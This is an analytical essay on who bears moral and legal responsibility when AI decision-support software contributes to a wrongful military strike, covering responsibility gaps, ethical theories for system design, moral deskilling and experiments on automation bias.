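Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects that the tracking condition is too demanding. A thermostat does what its owner wants, but it cannot recognise the owner's moral reasons. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and the office is too cold for him, the owner has neglected a duty but hasn't lost control of the thermostat. This objection works against anyone who expects the device itself to grasp moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mostly apply the condition to the device together with its users and surroundings,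 and they allow engineers to meet it by changing the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars a separate lane. The thermostat and its owner would together meet the condition if the owner checked the diary and turned up the heating before the visit.

An attack can satisfy both conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knows that a weapon can't distinguish civilians from combatants, and uses it for that reason, is in control in this sense and is plainly to blame.

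### Five people and one lorry

We can't use the conditions to judge who is responsible for the strike until we know more about the people involved. Suppose the developer trained the software on pictures with few industrial vehicles, and wrote in the manual that it sometimes mistakes drilling rigs for launchers. The integrator, who connected the software to the headquarters' map, left that warning off the screen to keep the display simple. An analyst who had one blurred picture marked the flag "confirmed". The defence minister had approved the system for this front based on its overall error rate, without asking how it performed near industrial sites.

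The commander had the last chance to prevent the deaths. If she asked for another view and the tarpaulin hid the drill from that camera too, she did what she could to find out. She would then owe the families an explanation, but it would be unfair to blame her. If she looked only at the score, she is to blame even though nobody had told her about drilling rigs, because she could have used the second camera. The bare screen and the four minutes lessen that blame somewhat.

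The analyst controlled what the commander heard. He knew the picture was blurred, so he is responsible for reporting a possibility as a confirmation. That may be a serious fault even though he had no say in whether to fire. If his superiors expected a hundred confirmations an hour, they share the blame.

Inquiries are most likely to overlook the integrator. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) uses the word for the people who fit software into an organisation, such as project managers, lawyers and interface specialists. They work between developers who know little about war and users who know little about software, and nobody notices them as long as they do their job well. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but targeting software needs integrators just as much. In this case the integrator had read the manual and controlled the screen, so she had the knowledge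 and control that blame requires.

Müller and colleagues also give reasons to be careful about blaming the integrator. Users tend to want simple screens. People testing an American planning tool in 2003 kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer options. Users may also outrank the integrator, overrule her or end her contract, and fear of this can keep her silent. If she asked to keep the warning and a general told her to remove it, the general should be the one to explain why. If integrators are given more responsibility, they should therefore also be given the authority to refuse.

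A system can fail even when every component works, as an example in the same paper shows. American officials discussed an imminent operation in Yemen in a group on the messaging app Signal. The encryption was sound, but they accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had stored the wrong number. Müller and colleagues think that trained integrators would have spotted the danger of using ordinary phones for such a discussion.

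The developer knew about this kind of mistake, though not about this particular lorry. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a matching duty not to make such checks unduly hard. A clear warning in the manual partly fulfils the designers' duty. A developer who sold the software for use in towns without ever testing it on industrial vehicles couldn't use ignorance as an excuse.

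The minister was furthest from the lorry, but he had the most control over the conditions in which everyone else worked, including the training, the number of cameras and where the software could be used. He is at fault for approving the system for this front without asking for the figures that mattered there, even though he could foresee that some flags would be wrong. He wouldn't be to blame for a wrong flag alone, since human analysts make mistakes too.

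All five could be seriously at fault, because one person's blame of this kind doesn't reduce another's. Punishing the analyst would not make the minister's failure any smaller. Or each of them may have acted reasonably and the three people died anyway. That would be a gap in responsibility, but a familiar one. Matthias himself mentions a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through nobody's fault, and notes that society bears the loss in such accidents. The gap argument counts against a particular system only if that system makes blameless killings common or hard to tell from negligent ones.

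### Advice nobody could have foreseen

In the lorry case, more care would often have helped, because the commander could look for launch tubes. Simpson is interested in advice that a commander cannot check in this way. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. The program estimated that a human player would have chosen that move about one time in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional player judging the match, first thought the move simply bad, but later said it had made all the earlier stones work together. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects planning software to show it in war.

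Simpson's example is a system that recommends sending a tank into a town, where doctrine would send infantry. The system may have calculated that there are hardly any enemy soldiers in the streets and that a fast attack will take a vital bridge. But the commander may not be able to see these calculations, and to her the plan looks likely to lose the tank. She can refuse and give up the advantage the system was bought to provide, or accept with only the system's general record to go on. Simpson points out that testing this record is the job of the people who procured and authorised the system. He concludes that a commander who uses the system as instructed escapes blame if the plan fails and deserves no praise if it works, and that responsibility moves to those who authorise and regulate the system.

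Simpson holds that some person or institution is always responsible for the system, in the sense of having to answer for it, but may not be to blame. In his view, a force may reasonably accept some risk to innocent people if the expected good is great enough, but the risk to civilians must be lower than it would be without the system, and as low as the technology allows. If a civilian dies even when these conditions are met, there may be what he calls a "blameworthiness gap".

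This is persuasive for the tank, where the commander is mostly risking her own troops for a military gain. It is much less persuasive for an attack that endangers civilians, because the proportionality rule requires somebody to judge the military advantage, and the commander can't see the advantage of an unpredictably brilliant plan. She may be able to count the houses near the bridge, but she would have to rely on the software's assessment that the bridge is worth the harm to them. The more surprising the advice, the weaker her grounds for finding the harm proportionate. A good record in exercises would help, but Simpson observes that a real enemy adapts.

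Simpson also extends his conclusion to ordinary advice that any officer might have given, which seems to go too far. His commander is excused because she followed the instructions for using the system, so her excuse depends on what those instructions require. If they require her to verify each target, the software's authorisation does not excuse her from doing so. He is right that this requirement would be harder to defend if the system had a much better record than its users. He argues that patients may choose an explanation they understand over a better treatment because the risk is their own, but commanders have no right to make that choice when it puts their soldiers or civilians at risk. If following the software is known to save lives, he thinks commanders have a duty to follow it.

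### Limits set in advance

Wood defends weapons that nobody supervises once they are launched. He is more worried about whether decision-support systems leave people in control, even though a person approves everything.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. Someone who knows this can confine the weapon to an area with no building sites, launch it at night when farmers are indoors, and program it to switch itself off after an hour. If it then destroys every tank in the area, it has done what the person wanted, and Wood calls it a "will-extending" system. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the person who sent it is responsible for having taken that risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building knowing that civilians might be inside. Wood's account applies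 only to competent users acting in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning after launch.

Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading", in which people let the machine decide for them. Whoever launches the anti-tank weapon has to think beforehand about the place, the bystanders and what might go wrong. With decision support, the recommendation comes first and influences everything the user thinks afterwards. People who trust the software more than themselves become what he calls "meat-robots pressing buttons". He grants that good design and training can prevent this, but calls decision-support systems the archetype of the problem.

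The grenade is a good answer to the original gap argument, because we hold people responsible for using weapons whose exact effects they can't predict, provided they understand the kind of harm the weapons may do. The contrast with decision support is weaker, because Wood compares a conscientious user of one machine with a passive user of the other. An officer in a hurry could launch the anti-tank weapon with its standard settings and without thinking about bulldozers. A commander with a decision-support system could do everything Wood recommends, such as excluding industrial districts from the search or writing down her own assessment of the lorry before she sees the score.

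Limits protect only against dangers that somebody thought of. They would have saved the drillers if the officer who drew the search area had known that the firm worked there. If the firm arrived that morning, the officer is responsible for accepting the risk that the map was out of date. Whether accepting it was reasonable depends on how quickly the district changes. Here, people at an earlier stage in the system's life have taken over part of the commander's control, so they also need some of the knowledge that she was supposed to have.

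### Captains and crumple zones

Several writers deny that there is any gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any gap in accountability results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. He points out that weapons have never had intentions and that people have always answered for using them. He sees trusting an algorithm without questioning it as no different from ordering fire based on an unverified report.

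Filler bases his model of responsibility on the captain of an American warship. If negligence causes a collision while she is asleep in her cabin, she loses her command, because under US Navy Regulations a captain remains responsible for the ship wherever she is. Filler also distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which means that a human being has to answer for the result. With a complete log of the lorry strike, the inquiry could learn what each person saw, but someone would still have to answer for the strike.

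This is a sound warning to commanders, and it applies well to careless ones. Filler adds that an officer who refuses a system that would have spared civilians is not blameless either. But the warship example doesn't show that the captain always deserves blame. By Filler's own account, captains lose their posts for failing to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision, which is a failing of their own. Removing a captain who had not failed in this way might still be a sensible rule, since it gives every captain a strong reason to train the crew, but it would not show that she did anything wrong.

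Sparrow had anticipated the proposal to hold the officer responsible. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes him accepting that we can insist on this, but only if we allow that officers will sometimes bear the entire responsibility for things they could not control.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how that happens in practice. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it. One case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for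 the water level, and the indirect reading was wrong. The managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

The operators did make mistakes, so the example shows that people can be at fault and still be scapegoats. The commander who looked only at the score is at fault, but she would also be a scapegoat if investigators stopped with her and never asked who removed the warning from the screen.

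Accepting blame beforehand is not enough to make it fair. Suppose the ministry has every commander sign a statement taking responsibility for all strikes that the software recommends. The signature can create real duties, such as learning the system's limits and declining to use it where it is unreliable, and it is fair to blame a commander who neglects them. It also makes clear who must face the families. But signing doesn't enable a commander to see what is under a tarpaulin. Fischer and Ravizza require people to take ownership of how they decide, but they also require that way of deciding to respond to reasons, and a signature can't make it do so.

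If the commander saw the test results, had time to check targets and could refuse the system without harming her career, then by signing she took on a risk that she understood, much as a surgeon does. If none of this was true, the statement she signed mainly protects the ministry.

### Blame, liability and command

Some of the disagreement arises because "responsible" has several meanings. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, and the conditions of control and knowledge apply to it directly. Legal liability is about who must pay or go to prison, and its conditions vary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal law typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, whereas strict liability requires little more than having caused the harm.

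Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap he describes look larger than it is. A parliament could close the financial part of the gap by making the state pay for every wrongful strike, whoever was at fault. Protocol I already makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and, where the case demands it, liable to pay compensation for breaking the rules of war. This would not satisfy Sparrow, because he wants somebody who can justly be held responsible, and state compensation doesn't identify such a person.

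Criminal law is much narrower. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. A commander who honestly took the drillers for a missile crew did not do that, even if she was lazy, though a court-martial might still convict her of neglecting her duty. Tracing can help prosecutors find the person who understood both the system and their own role, but it doesn't prove the intention the crime requires.

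Command responsibility has two meanings. Filler's captain is responsible for everything that happens aboard because of her position, and the usual penalty is the loss of her post. In international criminal law, military commanders are liable when forces under their effective control commit crimes that the commanders knew or should have known about and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. This liability requires that a subordinate committed a crime. Software can't commit one, so a general isn't liable under this doctrine merely because a program chose badly. But if officers under the general's command knowingly approved civilian targets, and the general saw the reports and did nothing, the general could be liable whether or not software had proposed the targets.

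Simpson's and Wood's arguments are mainly about moral responsibility. Simpson may be right that a commander deserves no blame if she follows an authorised system and the result is disastrous, but a ministry's certification of the software cannot cancel her legal duty to verify targets. Wood's limits can be evidence that the person who set them took care, which matters in law as well as in morals, but they don't excuse a commander who is watching the lorry and has time to look again.

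If the careful commander fired, the families might receive compensation and a full account of what happened, but they might have nobody they could fairly blame. If the other commander fired, they could fairly blame her and probably several people above her, even if no court convicted any of them.

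## Do virtue, duty and consequences call for different systems?

The people who design and buy military decision-support software have to decide in advance how much of the commander's work it should do. Guidance written for them usually draws on three kinds of ethical theory. Virtue ethics starts from character. *What is Virtue Ethics and why is it important?*, one of a set of teaching cards on military AI, sums it up in the question "What kind of person should I be?" Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that people must do some things and must never do others, whatever the results. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes. Its best-known version, utilitarianism, seeks the greatest good of the greatest number. In a paper on military ethics, the Simons Center (2026) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, adds that this requires equal consideration for everyone affected.

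Armed forces already use virtue, duty and consequences together. According to *Ethics for Drone Operators*, the ethics of war combines rules, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, with more utilitarian tests such as proportionality, while most militaries teach ethics to their soldiers through virtues. Combining the three causes little trouble when software is plainly bad, because a program that flagged every lorry would be unacceptable under all of them, but their conclusions differ more when software works well.

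### Judgement needs practice

Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. Practical wisdom also depends on practice, so an officer who stops making judgements may lose the ability to make them. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) calls this moral deskilling, by analogy with machinists whose skills lost their value when factories bought automated tools.

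She argues that nobody can act well reliably without moral skills, and that people acquire these only by making moral decisions repeatedly and learning from the results. If machines make the decisions, soldiers lose that practice, and they will lose the skills too unless they find it elsewhere. She doesn't claim that automation always has this effect. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work, and she calls deskilling "an empirical question" that depends on how people use a particular technology.

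Keeping a human supervisor doesn't solve the problem. Vallor argues that someone fit to overrule a decision must have made many of the same or similar decisions. A commander who approves flags for five years without ever identifying a vehicle herself may no longer be able to tell when a flag is wrong. The argument applies to systems that give advice as well as to weapons. One of Vallor's examples is an algorithm from the West Point military academy that ranks members of a terrorist network as targets and tends to place mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. She asks what moral skills the officers who relied on the ranking would still need, even if people carried out the raid.

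Vallor also thinks the loss would matter even if civilians fared no worse. She compares it to the loss of handicraft, which people would regret even if machines made equally good things. The comparison has limited force, because lives don't depend on handicraft. Her better reason is that shared standards of honour and restraint distinguish soldiers from mercenaries, sometimes lead enemies to spare each other, and make a decent peace possible afterwards. She suggests in *Armed Robots and Military Virtue* that armed robots could damage these standards whether or not they reduced casualties. But a consequentialist could count this harm too, since a bitter peace is a bad outcome.

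In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply the argument to software that advises commanders. They point out that deferring to a machine is a habit, so a commander who accepts recommendations without thinking is training herself not to think, even if the recommendations are more accurate and less biased than her own first ideas. They compare the temptation to take the quick answer to what Aristotle called *akrasia*, or weakness of will. The comparison fits a commander who knows she ought to open the second camera's picture and doesn't bother, but it fits less well if she has good grounds for trusting the software, because then she isn't acting against her own judgement.

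But Ringquist and Thompson also think an officer who routinely ignores software that could improve her decisions may lack prudence. They recommend teaching officers to plan both with and without AI, partly because commanders will sometimes have to manage without it.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, ask which virtues would let a commander make good use of a system that nobody fully understands. Besides the traditional soldierly virtues, they include intellectual ones, such as humility about what one knows and enough knowledge of algorithms to recognise when a system is near its limits. The commander also has to notice things the system was not built to detect. In "naked soldier" cases, for example, a soldier may hesitate to shoot an enemy who is a lawful target but is bathing or enjoying the sun. Software could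 identify the man correctly but miss the fact that made the soldier hesitate.

Their most practical idea is that judgement is a limited resource, which fatigue and stress use up and rest restores. A commander should hand tasks to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgement for critical decisions, and if neither her colleagues nor more predictable software can relieve her. In their example, an enemy is massing forces and may open a second front. The commander might let software sift the sensor reports, or let it run the whole targeting cycle against incoming missiles and drones, while she makes the other decisions herself.

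To prevent deskilling, Wood and Rebera propose that a commander who delegates tasks should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left. If she has more left, she has delegated too much. This goal seems dangerous, because she would have little in reserve for a surprise, and tired people may not notice how tired they are. Wood and Rebera do expect superiors to take decisions away from officers who can't judge their own limits. They also admit to knowing no "clear and surefire method" for protecting a narrow skill that officers always delegate first. Identifying vehicles in video is probably one such skill.

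A designer who took this seriously would have the commander record her own view of the lorry before seeing the score. The designer would also make sure she later learned what the lorry was, since practice without feedback teaches little. The software must never do so much of the judging that its supervisors forget how to judge for themselves. Vallor would let machines take over only where human judgement is "consistently and gravely inadequate" and leads to intolerable errors. Wood and Rebera would also let them take over when a commander is about to be overwhelmed.

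### Has anyone measured moral deskilling?

There is little evidence that decision-support systems cause moral deskilling. Vallor describes it as a risk, and Ringquist and Thompson argue from Aristotle without testing any officers. They discuss the speed of Israeli targeting in Gaza but decline to say whether it deskilled the people involved. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* likewise presents moral deskilling as a longer-term worry. The centre has also published experiments, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, but they test how advice affects immediate choices and don't measure how years of advice affect a person's skill.

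The closest real case concerns a technical skill, navigation by the stars. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn it once ships had GPS, but later restored the requirement so that the fleet would have a backup and sailors could recognise when GPS was malfunctioning (French and Lindsay 2022, *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*). So a navy can take the loss of a skill seriously and reverse it. But a navigator can check her estimate against the ship's true position, while an officer has no instrument that shows whether he has overlooked something morally important.

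By contrast, Rebera and Wood (2025) cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that soldierly virtues still matter in remote warfare. But most of those pilots still watch their targets and decide for themselves, so they keep the practice that Vallor (2014) wants to protect. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, she also allows that technology could improve moral skills, though she thinks market and cultural forces don't currently favour this.

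It is also unclear how much practice officers get now that software could take away. Many seldom decide whether to kill anyone, and Vallor concedes that not every commander currently has the necessary skill. Software that took a young officer through a hundred past cases, with their outcomes, might give her more practice than her predecessors had. Vallor doubts that simulations have enough "moral gravity" to produce real virtue. If that is right, it would be a problem for Koch's plan to train officers on his demonstrator.

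An army could test for moral deskilling by dividing officers into two groups at random, having one work with the software for a year and the other without it, and then giving both the same unfamiliar cases with the software switched off. Some cases would include a detail that no rule covers, such as an enemy crew pulling children out of a burning house. Assessors who didn't know which group each officer belonged to would record who noticed it. Until somebody runs such a test, moral deskilling remains a plausible risk of unknown size. That risk justifies modest precautions, such as regular exercises without the software, but it is a weak reason to keep a method that kills more people.

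### What does an army owe the people it targets?

Duty-based ethics sets limits that hold whatever the outcome. An army may not kill a captured driver to frighten his comrades into surrendering, even if this would shorten the war. A planning tool should therefore leave deliberate attacks on civilians off its list of options, however large the military gain. Judging proportionality still involves weighing harm, but only the harm that an attack on a military target would do to others.

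A more disputed claim, based on dignity, is that an army owes the people it may kill a decision by someone who understands what killing is and can answer for it. In *Transcending weapon systems*, an article for the ICRC's blog, Klaus extends this argument to decision support. Soldiers expect to risk their lives under human commanders who weigh the consequences. Klaus thinks software that calculates likely deaths may reduce soldiers and civilians to data points and obscure the moral significance of the choice. He accepts that armed forces already estimate civilian harm with basic computer tools, but worries about how far AI could take this.

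The woman next door is better off if the damage estimate lists her as one expected death than if it leaves her out, so counting people can't be what is wrong here. Klaus's complaint has more force when the commander reads the number and stops there, because then nobody considers the woman herself and the software has replaced the commander's judgement about her.

Artillery poses a harder problem for the dignity argument. Gunners who shell a trench don't think about each man in it, yet few people believe that every barrage violates the dignity of those it kills. A defender of the argument could reply that an officer had reasons for attacking that trench and could state them. But this defence would require only reasons for the attack as a whole, not attention to each person. An officer who sends a well-understood weapon into a carefully chosen area might meet that requirement too.

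Filler also doubts that human decisions are as open to scrutiny as the argument implies. Fear, memory and time pressure have always obscured how people decide under stress, whereas software can record the information it used and the options it rejected. Filler sees unpredictability as the real ethical problem, because commanders are legally expected to foresee, within reason, what their weapons will do.

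*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that machines cannot commit war crimes and can only malfunction or make mistakes. That may reassure people who worry about cruelty, but it is the problem for those who think an army owes its targets a decision someone can answer for, since the drillers' families would be told that a malfunction killed their relatives. A more optimistic assessment from NDU Press (2020) treats dehumanisation as an important objection to both weapons and decision support but holds that armed forces can address it if they attend to it throughout development, purchase and use.

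On the duty view, the lorry display should show who is likely to get hurt, and the system should record who answers for the approval. It must never offer a forbidden act as an option, or let an attack on people go ahead merely because nobody objected in time. The system could most easily take over the decision where the target isn't a person. An incoming missile isn't owed a human decision, so the dignity argument is hardly an objection to a ship's automatic defences, provided that the crew has made sure no airliner is likely to enter their line of fire.

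### When the commander is the weaker part

A consequentialist would keep human judgement only where it leads to better results. The case for machines starts with the flaws in how people decide. Psychologists have documented over 200 biases that distort people's decisions, although many economists have assumed that people calculate which option serves their preferences best. For example, people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe and give too much weight to whatever stands out. Commanders do this too, and they get tired. According to a 2023 US Army planning handbook, commanders usually begin to leave out important guidance as an operation drags on.

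These mental shortcuts also let an experienced officer see at once what matters, and a good enough decision now may be better than an ideal one that comes too late. Software might therefore help most by supporting intuition. It could compare terrain, weather and forces to reduce twenty possible plans to three, or draw diagrams that help a commander picture the battle. A watch could track her sleep and pulse and warn her when she is unfit to decide, which would help with the tired commanders in Wood and Rebera's scheme. But the watch would collect intimate data, and officers who felt spied on might refuse to wear it.

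The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further and believes that robots can obey the laws of war better than people can. French and Lindsay quote his view that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey those laws amid the horror of battle. At a 2013 conference, the writer Rosa Brooks asked how anyone could justify not using machines that were better than people at judging when to kill. *Rosa's Dystopia* (2013), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, replied that the broader moral harm would far outweigh the benefit of better tactical decisions. Both arguments rest on consequences and differ only over what those consequences would be.

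To show that machines do better than people, somebody has to compare the two on the same cases, not just list human failings, and the result will depend on what they count. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* contrasts virtue-based ethics with the standard model of an agent in AI, which maximises expected utility under a given performance measure. If the measure covers only launchers destroyed and civilians killed, the calculation will ignore whether officers will still be able to judge in five years.

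For a consequentialist, a good system would report its error rate in current conditions and pass a case to a person whenever the person was more likely to be right. On this view, an army should never keep a human step that makes results worse just because it looks reassuring. Software may take over a task once it does better than people overall, and people should take the task back if that changes. This may happen sooner in some places than in others. Omand notes in Engelsberg Ideas that war at sea poses less challenging ethical issues than a complex battle on land.

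### Four per cent or six?

Suppose an army tests its software on 1,000 lorries and later establishes what each one was. The software alone makes 40 errors (4%), and the commander working with it makes 60 (6%).

A consequentialist who only counts errors would choose the software. But some errors are strikes on ordinary lorries and others are missed launchers, and the two do different amounts of harm. Suppose the software would strike 35 ordinary lorries and miss 5 launchers, while the commander would strike 20 ordinary lorries and miss 40 launchers. If each wrongful strike kills three people, as the one on the drilling firm's lorry did, the software's strikes would kill 45 more innocent people than the commander's. But the commander would miss 35 more launchers. If each of those went on to kill more than about 1.3 people on average (45 divided by 35), using the software would still save lives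 overall.

The totals also don't show whether the commander does better in some districts than in others. She corrected 15 of the software's wrongful strikes but rejected 35 launchers that the software had identified correctly. Suppose all 15 corrections came from industrial districts, where she knows the local firms, but only 5 of the 35 mistaken rejections did. The army could then let her decide in those districts and leave the rest to the software. This would produce 30 errors, fewer than either the software or the commander made across the whole area.

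On many duty-based views, killing the drillers is worse than failing to stop a launcher, because the army, not the enemy, does the killing. Someone who starts from duty therefore wouldn't settle the matter by adding up errors. The distinction favours the commander, who strikes 20 ordinary lorries where the software would strike 35, and she can also answer for each decision.

If the commander's extra errors were mostly wrongful strikes, the duty view would be hard to defend, because more innocent people would die so that a person could decide about each of them. If asked beforehand, the woman next door would surely have preferred a lower risk of death to having a person decide about her. A duty theorist could accept this and hold a senior officer responsible for the software and the limits on its use. Anyone who still insisted that the commander decide would have to explain why a right meant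 to protect the woman should make her less safe.

Under Vallor's test, the commander would probably stay, since an error rate of 6% against the machine's 4% is hardly grave inadequacy. Wood and Rebera would keep her too, unless the flags came faster than she could deal with them. They could add that the software's error rate may not stay at 4%. If the enemy introduced new camouflage, the software might err on 20% of the lorries with it, and a practised commander on only 7%. Once more than about 13% of lorries had the new camouflage, the commander would make fewer errors overall than the software. A commander who had lost her skills couldn't provide this protection.

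That is a strong reason to keep commanders in practice, but not all of that practice has to come from live strikes. A just and compassionate officer wouldn't want to put innocent people at higher risk for her own moral development. Virtue ethics therefore seems to favour practice in exercises and on old cases, along with live decisions in the districts where the commander does better anyway.

### Can one system satisfy all three?

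*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research, infers that no single ethical system would suit every situation. It lists flexibility as a strength of virtue ethics, but reports that the approach is very difficult to implement and offers little specific guidance. Some designers therefore combine theories. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, distinguishes combinations that rank their theories from those that don't. Without a ranking, someone else has to resolve conflicts between the theories later, and may have only four minutes to do so.

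Arkin's design for autonomous weapons ranks rules above outcomes. Rules from the laws of war mostly govern the weapon, and an "ethical governor" suppresses lethal action that would break them, even if the outcome would be good. Another component can make the rules stricter.

Johnson (2025), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, proposes combining virtue ethics with "deontological constraints and consequentialist reasoning" in decision support. The virtue ethics draws on exemplarism, the idea that people learn to act well by following admirable examples. The safeguards include mandatory ways to override the system, training for specific contexts, and measures to keep users' trust in line with the system's reliability. A 2026 conference version with the same title adds "tiered ethical overrides", a log of dissent and a measure of how often users override the system.

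The word "constraints" suggests that duties limit the other two, and "tiered" suggests some ranking, but neither abstract states an order of priority, which the lorry case needs. An override would let the commander reject the software's answer, but she would need to know whether she should, given that her rejections increased the total number of errors. She can't learn this from the frequency of overrides, because a low figure could mean either that the software is good or that its users are passive.

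In Koch's design, software handles the rules and the mission's effects, while officers supply the virtues. Koch and Matter call for a "holistic ethical framework" that leads into systems engineering. This division handles some conflicts well. If an effective plan breaks the rules, the software's check should reveal it, and if a plan passes the check but troubles the commander, she can refuse it. But the division leaves open what to do when relying on software improves the mission's effects but gives officers less practice in the virtues Koch wants them to acquire. They lose more of that practice with each task the software takes over as trust in it grows.

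French and Lindsay would have AI generate options and leave the choice to people. They say the system must never present only one course of action, because a single option becomes "the voice of authority". It could set out the pros and cons of each option and remind users of the rules, but people would interpret them. They hope this would help soldiers who, under stress, see only two choices when there are more. One of their examples is Haditha, in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005. The Marines failed to notice that a car was riding too high to be full of weapons and explosives. Software might have reported that the car wasn't carrying a heavy load, and reminded them of any rule against firing unless fired upon. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, a peer who questioned the orders could free others to refuse, and French and Lindsay think software could have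 a similar effect.

In their proposal, the commander is responsible for resolving conflicts. They deliberately don't tell her how, because they think people can recognise when something lawful is still wrong. The reminder about the rules goes further than a list of options, because "current rules of engagement prohibit firing" is close to an instruction. This exception seems reasonable, since soldiers can often reconsider after a mistaken warning but can't undo a mistaken strike.

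Offering several options works better for plans than for facts. The commander could use a list that included waiting until the lorry had left the houses, sending a drone closer and choosing a smaller weapon. But a screen that lists both "launcher" and "drilling rig" gives her no reason to believe one over the other. If the system also shows probabilities, an entry marked 92% will look much like a recommendation. The designers also influence the choice by deciding which options the software can generate. Phoning the drilling firm might have saved three lives, but that option would be on the list only if somebody had thought to include it.

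## What do experiments show about people judging with machine advice?

Researchers can test how people respond to machine advice, which partly determines whether a commander examines the evidence or looks only at the machine's score. In most of the experiments, volunteers classify an image or choose an action, receive advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and then give a final answer.

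Researchers usually look for automation bias or its opposite, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. A change of answer isn't enough to show a bias. Someone who guesses that a lorry is harmless, hears that a well-tested program disagrees, and changes her mind may be acting sensibly. To call the change a bias, we have to know how accurate she and the program each were, and what she had reason to believe about the accuracy of both.

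### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in training.

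In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their initial answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. Horowitz and Kahn's model predicts a rate of 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They explain this by the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

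If that is right, a short course on AI could leave officers more credulous than no course at all. But the differences are only a few percentage points, and the study compared different people instead of following the same people through a course. It also included few real experts, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions perfectly. The rates measure reliance, not bias, because nobody had told the participants that the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss.

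### Why did the cadets resist bad advice?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
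| Changed their answer after advice, according to the results text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice in the easier rounds (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of switching rates, but in both, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. The estimate for wrong advice is more informative because it covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide, so a careful person could see that the AI was wrong.

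The practice scores complicate the comparison between the public and the cadets. The public barely did better than guessing between the two possible answers, even without time pressure, so they had good reason to defer to an adviser with supposedly extensive training. The cadets had more reason to trust their own judgement. The gap remains after Kahn and colleagues' model adjusts for practice scores, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation, although five rounds measure skill only roughly.

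The comparison understates how well the cadets did in one respect. Wrong advice can only mislead someone who started with the right answer, so the cadets, being more accurate, had more opportunities to be misled. If each group was as accurate in the easier rounds as it had been in practice, wrong advice misled the public in about 35% of the cases where it could have, and the cadets in about 11%.

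The description of the adviser also affected cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in training. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response suggests that officers will use information about a system's testing if the screen shows it, which is encouraging for designers. But the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so a supplier who exaggerated its tests could presumably mislead cadets in the same way.

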